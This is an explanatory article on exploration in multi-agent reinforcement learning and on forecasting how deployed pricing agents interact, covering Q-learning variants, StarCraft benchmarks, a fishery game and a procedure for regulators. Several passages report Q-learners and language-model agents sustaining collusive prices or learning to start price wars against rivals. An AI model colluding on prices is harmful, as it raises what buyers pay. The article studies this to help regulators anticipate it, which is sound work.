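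Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. If e = r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) is the difference between the new observation and the old estimate, the agent uses two learning rates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αe if e is positive, and Q(s, a) + βe otherwise, with β smaller than α

With β = α, this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the agent never lowers its estimates. If joint b yields 14 or 0, its estimated value settles near 14α/(α + β) for small learning rates, which is below 11 only if β is more than about 0.27α. But for both agents to prefer a to c against a random partner, β must be less than about 0.14α. No ratio of β to α meets both conditions, so the agents also need a suitable exploration schedule. As their partners explore less, they can find a with less optimism, meaning a higher β/α.

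Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration settings for each method and ran each test 500 times. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Method | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing game, joint b random | Climbing game, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
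| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ tracks both the average and the highest reward of each action. It sets each action's value between the two, closer to the highest the more often that reward occurs. It therefore gives less weight to a reward of 14 that comes only half the time. The method was developed only for games with a single state.

Lenient learning makes forgiveness temporary. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version in which the agent always accepts good news but accepts bad news only with probability

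exp(−K × T(s, a))

Here T(s, a) is a separate temperature for each action in each state, and K is a constant. The temperature controls how often the agent ignores disappointing results, not how randomly it chooses actions. It starts high and is multiplied by a factor λ with each update for that action in that state. When K × T(s, a) is 5, the agent ignores over 99 percent of disappointing results, and when it is 0.1, about 10 percent. With λ = 0.99, the drop from 5 to 0.1 takes about 390 updates.

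A lenient agent eventually averages its rewards, so it can correct an estimate inflated by early luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that lenient learners are robust to random rewards, while hysteretic learners still tend towards inferior policies when such rewards are misleading. But if leniency fades while teammates are still exploring heavily, the −30 penalties lower the agent's estimate of action a's value. The designer therefore has to coordinate the exploration and leniency schedules, and Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their tests partly because tuning them was too difficult.

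Random rewards are harder to interpret in larger teams. In a multiplayer version of the penalty game, when rewards were random, hysteretic learners found a best outcome in 99 percent of runs with two agents, but in only 14 percent with four and 56 percent with five. Without random rewards, they succeeded in at least 91 percent of runs at every team size.

### Exploring at the same time

Optimism changes how agents interpret failed experiments, but coordinating the experiments could prevent many of the failures. If N agents each explore independently with probability ε, all of them explore in the same round with probability εᴺ, while at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For five agents at ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 41 percent. In most experiments, therefore, only one or two agents depart from the team's current plan.

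Suppose two agents in the climbing game have settled on b and explore independently at ε = 0.1. When one agent tries a, the other plays b 93 percent of the time, so the average reward for a is −27.6. That average would be −6.3 if the agents explored in the same rounds but drew their actions separately, and 11 if they also drew the same action.

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) coordinates exploration over whole episodes. It builds on QMIX, which trains a team centrally but lets each agent act on its own observations. QMIX gives each agent its own action values and combines them into a team value that can never fall when one of them rises. This lets each agent pick its best action separately, but the network cannot represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does.

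Mahajan and colleagues give the example of a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. If QMIX learns from all combinations equally often, it estimates the reward at 6.08 when both choose A and 11.87 when both choose C, so the agents choose C. More exploration doesn't solve this. Mahajan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that QMIX learns an inferior policy in such games, and for a fixed training time this bound rises with the exploration rate.

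MAVEN draws a random variable at the start of each episode and gives it to all the agents, which keep it until the episode ends. Each value leads to a different joint behaviour, and training rewards the agents for making these behaviours easy to tell apart. The team can therefore try a whole plan together, whereas with the action repetition used for single agents, each agent would persist with its own plan. In a ten-step game with a maximum total reward of 13, MAVEN reached a median of 13 over 20 runs, while QMIX with epsilon-greedy exploration got stuck at 10. MAVEN also changes the network and the training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploring together.

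Agents without central training can coordinate by exchanging very little information. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) describes a method in which each agent broadcasts one bit at the start of a phase to signal "explore" or "exploit". If any agent signals "explore", they all explore. Five agents that each signal "explore" with probability 0.1 therefore explore together in 41 percent of phases.

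In an exploration phase, each agent draws a complete strategy at random and keeps to it, apart from occasional random moves. At the end of the phase, it sends another bit to signal "content" or "discontent". An agent that could have done noticeably better by changing only its own strategy always signals discontent. Otherwise, in the simplest version, it signals content with probability ξ^(C − U), where U is its payoff, C is an upper limit on payoffs and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Each agent counts how often everyone signaled content when it used each of its strategies, and in exploitation phases it uses the strategy with the highest count.

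In the climbing game, the agents would draw joint a and joint b equally often. With C = 11 and ξ = 0.5, both agents are always content after joint a. After joint b, each is content with probability 1/16, so both are content with probability 1/256. All other combinations leave at least one agent discontent. The count for a therefore grows much faster, even though a has a poor average payoff during exploration.

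Kiremitci and colleagues let the probability of signalling "explore" fall in proportion to 1/k, where k is the phase number. They prove that the team's total loss, compared with always playing the best equilibrium, then grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a term caused by random moves within phases. The proof requires a single best equilibrium and phases long enough for accurate estimates. Learning can be very slow. Simulations with three agents, three states and three actions had 19,683 combinations of strategies and ran for a million phases of at least 200 rounds each.

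A shared random seed can also make the agents' actions match. In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), which covers symmetric games, including social dilemmas, agents estimate only what each action would earn if everyone took it. They update an estimate only when a one-bit signal indicates that all their actions matched. If the agents agree on a seed before training, their random number generators pick matching actions in every round, so they learn from every round. Identical sellers using confidence-bound algorithms matched their experiments in a similar way, though nobody intended it.

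Without the seed, the agents' actions rarely match. If five agents explore independently at ε = 0.5 and each has eight actions, all five will choose a given action that none of them currently prefers only about once in a million rounds.

### Exploration schedules in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. The usual measure of success is the share of battles won. In the standard schedule, ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps and then stays there. This decline, called annealing, takes up only the first 2.5 percent of a training run of two million steps.

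Other studies have used different annealing lengths. *NA2Q* (2023) kept 50,000 steps for easy and hard maps but used 100,000 for "super hard" ones. The longer annealing was part of its general set-up, so its win rates do not show what that change contributed.

Once annealing ends, the agents on a team almost never all explore in the same step. On the super hard map 6h_vs_8z, where six agents fight eight enemies, this happens only about once in 64 million steps at ε = 0.05.

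*Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration* (2023) replaced the fixed schedule with an exploration probability for each agent that could rise and fall during training, depending on how closely the agents' actions and observations were correlated. In one run on 6h_vs_8z, an agent explored heavily around step 240,000, much less around 510,000 and heavily again around 960,000. The team began to win when exploration dropped, did worse when it rose again and reached its highest win rate at the end, when exploration was low.

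The researchers tested each part of the method by removing one at a time on this map, with five random seeds. The adaptive schedule, which controls when agents explore, helped more here than the learned exploration policy, which controls what they try. Agents that explored at random on the adaptive schedule did much better than ordinary QMIX, while agents with the learned policy and a fixed final exploration rate did only slightly better.

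Which actions agents try when exploring can matter too. *Exploiting Semantic Epsilon Greedy Exploration Strategy in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaced QMIX's epsilon-greedy rule with one that sometimes restricts an agent to a randomly chosen group of actions. This improved performance on all the super hard maps tested. The paper points out that agents on the harder maps often have to move together for many steps to reach a good position, and separate random moves seldom get them there.

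These StarCraft results date from 2019 to 2023, and the learning methods have changed since then, but epsilon schedules are still in use. *HLSMAC* (2025), a newer StarCraft suite that tests higher-level strategy, includes the starting value, final value and annealing time of ε among its training settings.

### A fishery with different exploration rates

Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the exploration rate in a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent chooses a catch between 0 and 50 tons, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 20 tons per agent. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons a year, without reducing the stock. The table shows the average yearly catch per agent for ordinary Q-learners whose reward was the team's average catch. They explored at a constant rate for a million steps and then stopped exploring for the test.

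| Agents | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113 | 62 | 2 |
| 10 | 107 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 32 | 40 | 12 |
| 200 | 20 | 24 | 48 |

In the small teams, more exploration led to much smaller catches, probably because the agents learned to compensate for one another's random fishing. A random choice averages about 21 tons, so at ε = 0.5 random choices alone take almost 11 tons per agent each month. That is slightly more than a full lake can sustain, so an agent does best not to fish when it isn't choosing at random.

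The agents' preferred catches fit this explanation. With five agents and a full lake, these catches averaged 9.4, 5.2 and 0.2 tons at the three exploration rates. Adding the random catches brings the total to between 10 and 11 tons at each rate. The agents had learned roughly the right total for a team that keeps exploring, and they fished too little once exploration stopped.

With 200 agents, a single agent's choice barely affects the average catch, so it is very hard for agents to learn from that average. At ε = 0.3, the agents' preferred catch from a full lake was 21.4 tons, almost exactly what choosing at random would give. The larger catch at ε = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that exploration helped large teams learn.

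Kant-Q agents with a shared seed caught the full 120 tons each at every team size. When they explored independently at ε = 0.5, they caught 50 tons each in a team of five and 20 in a team of 200. Their success depends on every agent using the same method. Because Kant-Q agents learn only when all actions match, they cannot detect or punish an agent that always takes more than its share.

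## Predicting how deployed learning agents will behave together

Unlike the designer of a Kant-Q team, a company that releases an agent into a market usually can't choose how the other agents learn. Its agent will interact with programs that other companies trained, and a forecast of their joint behaviour depends on whether each program is still learning.

Some owners freeze their agent's policy after training, so exploration affects its behavior only through what it learned before release. Others let the agent keep updating its estimates but allow little or no random exploration, because experiments cost money. Others retrain the agent every few weeks or months and freeze it in between.

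### Frozen agents and strangers

Two frozen agents are the easiest to forecast. A frozen Q-learner with 15 prices and a memory of one round always picks the same price in the same state, and there are only 225 states. Two such agents must return to an earlier state within 225 rounds, and from then on they repeat the same cycle. A forecaster who has both Q-tables can run the pair from every state and see which cycle follows.

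Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, 2022) trained pairs of Q-learners in the market of the 2020 pricing experiment, but with 20 prices and several cost levels. They then matched sellers from separate training runs. The original pairs had average profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87, but the newly matched sellers earned about the Nash profit on average, however long they played. When the new rival differed from the training partner only in its costs, the gain fell by 72 percent on average.

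Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a larger test with the original 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million rounds each, then made 2,000 random matchings of agents from different runs. On a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 in the original pairs to 0.134 in the new ones. New pairs whose agents had settled on the same price in training still averaged only 0.138, so the drop came from incompatible reactions to other prices rather than from different target prices.

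Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace this to fading exploration. As ε falls, the agents visit fewer states, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects only a few visits. An agent paired with a stranger then ends up in those rarely visited states. The researchers did not vary the exploration schedule, but they spread the same amount of training over more prices. The average within pairs fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, as their explanation predicts.

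A cooperative opponent didn't help much either. When the frozen agents met a grim-trigger seller that began at a high price, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds and set off permanent low prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment in which people could hand their pricing to a frozen algorithm, defends self-play training on the ground that it yields strategies that generalise across opponents. The matching tests suggest that the strategies of ordinary Q-learners with 15 or 20 prices don't generalise in this way.

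The effect of a new partner depends on what the agent can observe. Arslan and colleagues swapped the partners of trained agents and found that profits fell by 0.33 on their scale when agents could see rivals' prices, but by only 0.02 when they could not. Eschenbaum and colleagues likewise found that sellers who saw only their own last price charged almost the same prices against rivals they had not trained with as they did in training. This is nearly inevitable because, once its policy is fixed, such a seller follows the same path from a given starting price whatever its rival does.

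### Agents that keep learning

When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained sellers new partners in the 2020 study, prices fell but mostly recovered, because the sellers kept updating their estimates. Luo and colleagues put the time this recovery takes at roughly 40,000 rounds. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high prices return when they let agents keep updating without exploring, although they consider the process too slow for a real market.

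The sellers needed no random moves because their estimates from former partners worked like optimistic starting values. Frozen sellers couldn't revise their estimates, so their prices never recovered.

The calendar time depends on how often sellers change prices.

| Rounds | One an hour | One every 15 minutes | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 months | 3.4 months | 1 week |
| 40,000 | 4.6 years | 14 months | 4 weeks |
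| 1.5 million | 171 years | 43 years | 2.9 years |

The last row shows roughly how long the original sellers took to settle. It overstates the time before buyers pay more, because Calvano and colleagues found that profits began to rise long before learning ended. But markets also change while the programs learn. When Calvano and colleagues had an additional seller enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, the profit gain fell below 0.6.

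### A test lasting three months

In a study for the 2026 AAMAS conference, Luo and colleagues asked whether high prices could emerge within 10,000 rounds if each owner chose the agent that suited it best. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners with varying learning rates, exploration rates and decay speeds, then sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how much each earned with its training partner and against an opponent that exploited it as well as possible.

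An owner then chose one of ten combinations of policy type and learning rate to use after release. The researchers simulated games between agents that had not trained together and looked for equilibria in the owners' choices.

With equal costs of 1, both owners in one equilibrium chose a learning rate of 0.5 and policies that cooperated well but were easy to exploit. Fast updating protected these policies from exploitation, and profits ended about 70 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. The figure was about 50 percent in another equilibrium, where the owners randomised among three options. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80 percent with little or no further learning. The high learning rate probably explains why agents that had not trained together needed less time here than in the 2020 test, which used a rate of 0.15.

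These agents chose the action with the highest Q-value, so their starting values determined how much they experimented. Luo and colleagues rescaled each agent's starting Q-table so that its highest value matched a collusive outcome, a competitive one or a point halfway between. When owners could choose between the collusive and halfway settings, in equilibrium they chose only the halfway setting, and profits were lower. With the competitive setting, agents hardly changed their policies. An outsider who knew the algorithm, the learning rate and that there was no random exploration could still forecast wrongly without knowing how the owner had scaled the table.

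Unequal costs had a larger effect. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, high prices did not last, because the lower-cost seller's owner did best with a competitive policy. In the 2020 experiment, sellers with costs of 1 and 0.5 still had a profit gain of 0.76. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to letting owners choose policies. But their sellers had not learned together before and had limited time to interact, whereas the 2020 sellers had learned together until their behavior settled, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the owners' choice.

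The equilibria assume that each owner chooses from only the ten options and knows its rival's costs. With equal costs, the collusive outcome still occurred when the researchers offered a finer choice of learning rates, so it did not require owners to agree on one exact setting.

### What retraining does

The effect of retraining depends on what the new agent trains against. Suppose two retailers change prices every 15 minutes and each retrains its agent every 90 days against copies of itself in a simulator. Each release then pairs two agents that have never trained against each other. If the agents stay frozen between releases, prices should start near the Nash level and stay there. If they keep updating slowly, they have 8,640 rounds before the next release, about a fifth of the number that high prices took to return in the 2020 test.

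A retailer might instead train its new agent against its rival's current policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best reply to each partner's frozen policy and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, even though a one-round price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. The first retailer to retrain this way would therefore probably start to undercut its rival, unless the rival's policy made cooperation the best reply. Luo and colleagues found some policies of this kind among their trained Q-learners.

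A third source of training data is the retailer's own sales records. These may contain few useful experiments, and the earlier calculation showed that when sellers re-estimate demand from prices that moved together, their estimates can seem to confirm a price above the Nash level. If one supplier retrains both agents together, they will already have learned against each other, and prices could be high from the first day. These forecasts extend results from single matchups, so a proper test would repeat the whole cycle of training and release.

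### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they treated abrupt changes in how a station set its prices as signs of adoption. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. This method works if the headquarters' decision affects a station's margins only through the software.

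In a 2020 working-paper version of their study, Assad and co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when only one adopted it, but rose by 28 percent when both did.

If the software had only helped stations find better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. The results suggest that the programs affected each other. But the researchers could observe prices and not the programs themselves, so they could not tell whether the software learned or, if it did, how it explored. Simple rules that react quickly to a rival could also raise margins. Arslan and colleagues cite work by Brown and MacKay in which fast, reactive pricing algorithms raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

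The study gives forecasters good evidence that a rival's software matters, but none for any particular exploration schedule. It also doesn't show that the simulated algorithms are the ones in use, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing.

### Sampling temperature in language models

A language model samples each piece of text from a softmax distribution, and its sampling temperature has the same role in the formula as T does for a softmax learner. But a fixed model doesn't update its parameters after a random price cut, so results about learning at different temperatures apply to it only by analogy. The cut can still affect later decisions if the prompt includes past rounds, because the model may adapt to that record.

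In several recent experiments, temperature made little difference to cooperation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents preserved a shared resource in every run at all four temperatures tested. When one agent had the power of a king, GPT-4o-mini groups exhausted the resource in every run at every temperature. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in a game where a group must raise enough money to avert a risk. Average contributions barely changed in four of the five models. By contrast, one of those models never reached the target with a hint in the prompt and always reached it once the hint was removed.

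Temperature has a clearer effect when success depends on how random the models' choices are. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), higher temperatures helped models that had to give different answers and hurt those that had to give the same one. However, raising the temperature doesn't make models randomise accurately. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, and one model picked the less likely action in about 37 percent of replies at every temperature.

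Other results are less reassuring. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), the effect of temperature varied by model: two models mostly cooperated at both 0.3 and 0.7, while two others were harder to predict. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that even a temperature of 0.1 can drastically change a model's strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model's opponent chose moves at random, so the experiment doesn't show how two such agents would affect each other.

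Language models with fixed weights can adapt through their prompts far faster than Q-learners can by updating their tables. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents began sustained price collusion after 195 rounds on average. When one of these agents faced a trained Q-learner, it tried to coordinate on higher prices, but the Q-learner did not respond, whether or not it was still learning.

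The history in an agent's prompt can determine the outcome. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini set prices for 50 rounds, with four prices to choose from. With no earlier history or strategic advice in its prompt, the model charged the competitive price unless play began in a collusive state. Two versions whose prompts included past games against robustly cooperative opponents came close to full collusion, both against themselves and against each other.

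Arslan and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5 models earned more with a permanent partner than with a new one every round when the prompt left out the rival's price. Two other model families showed no such difference. The model, the prompt and the history therefore seem more useful than the temperature alone for predicting how such agents will behave.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

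Random choices do affect learning when a developer further trains a language model with reinforcement learning. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several attempts at the same task. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts make the same choice, training has no alternative to compare it with, so the model can learn only from actions it already tries.

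In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in a pricing game. The model's scripted rival undercut the monopoly price in about half of the rounds and stopped for ten rounds only after a costly price war. Starting such a war early enough would have been profitable. In each of nine training runs, however, the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a price cut, and it learned to match the rival's cuts instead.

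The researchers then replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars in 30 to 58 percent of its own replies. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war unaided in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience as the language model. With the same amount of experience, they found it in only one of 50 runs.

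Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing exploration in trained language models. It shows that exploration can change what an agent learns without changing the joint outcome as one might expect. When Tran and Yu paired each model trained with forced wars with a copy of itself, only one of the four pairs sustained high prices that made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Four of the nine pairs trained without forced wars did so, because matching a rival's cut can also deter it.

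Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary multi-agent GRPO drove several models towards greedy play in three social dilemmas, although the models began with cooperative tendencies. The same training method can miss a price war, because that requires a particular low price at a particular moment, whereas defection in a prisoner's dilemma is a single, easily sampled action. The researchers produced cooperation by changing the learning rule to account for the other agent's learning, but they did not vary exploration separately.

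Developers often also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started with. *DICE* (2026), a method for training several language models together, rejects an update that moves too far from the reference. For a single choice with known rewards, a standard penalty of weight β leads to

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Σ P₀(a′) exp(r(a′)/β)

where P₀(a) is the reference model's probability of action a and r(a) is the action's reward. If the reference model chooses every action equally often, this is the softmax formula with temperature β. If it chooses one action 2,000 times as often as another, the rarer action must earn about 7.6β more to become equally likely.

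In the first stag hunt, with β = 1 and a reference model that chooses at random, the only rest point has both agents hunting hare 94 percent of the time. If the reference model instead hunts stag 90 percent of the time, the only rest point has them hunting stag 95 percent of the time. The penalty is equally strong in both cases, but it pulls the agents towards a different reference model in each.

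This calculation is an analogy too, since it assumes two actions and accurate estimates of both. Tran and Yu used no such penalty, so their results can't test it. A useful experiment would vary β while keeping the model, game and training budget fixed.

### A forecasting procedure

Suppose a regulator wants to forecast the prices of the two retailers that update every 15 minutes and retrain every 90 days. It has access to their programs and a simulator of the market.

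1. **Set the horizon by the calendar.** There are 8,640 rounds between releases. The regulator should report average prices over the whole period as well as at the end, and run some simulations ten times as long to see whether prices are still moving.

2. **Record how the agents learned and what they still do.** This means the exploration rule and its definition, how fast exploration fades, the learning rate (a rival explanation for many apparent effects of exploration), the discount factor, the starting values, the available prices and what each agent observes. The record should also name the training partners and any common supplier. For a language model, it should add the model version, full prompt, history, sampling temperature, training method and penalty weight.

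3. **Compare the exploration with the size of the task.** At ε = 0.01, a retailer's agent makes about 86 random moves between releases. If its table has 3,375 Q-values, random exploration will leave most of them untouched, and the agent will be close to frozen outside its usual states.

4. **Choose the opponents.** Each agent should face its training partner, strangers from separate training runs, a different algorithm and a seller with different costs. Scripted opponents should include one that always charges the Nash price, one that always charges a high price and one that punishes cuts. The regulator should also train a new agent against each frozen policy, to see what a rival could gain by retraining.

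5. **Vary the settings for one agent, then for both.** Constant exploration rates of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 would be a reasonable start, along with slower and faster decay during training. Learning rates and starting values need separate tests. Owners choose settings for their own profit, so the regulator should also check which combinations neither owner would want to leave.

6. **Run enough independent cases.** For two frozen tabular agents, all 225 starting states give an exact answer. For a population of possible agents, the regulator needs many separately trained pairs. If an outcome never occurs in 300 independent pairs, its probability is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A forced price cut in each pair can help show what keeps prices high.

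7. **State the forecast as a range, with its conditions.** If the agents are frozen Q-learners from separate suppliers, a reasonable first guess is a price close to the Nash level. Joint training by one supplier would move that guess most of the way to the monopoly price. If the agents still update quickly from optimistic values and have equal costs, intermediate or high prices become plausible within a single release period.

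The regulator should then compare the forecast with prices after the next release. If they differ, it should first check whether the retailers changed their agents' partners, starting values or prompts, because each has changed outcomes even when the exploration rate stayed the same.
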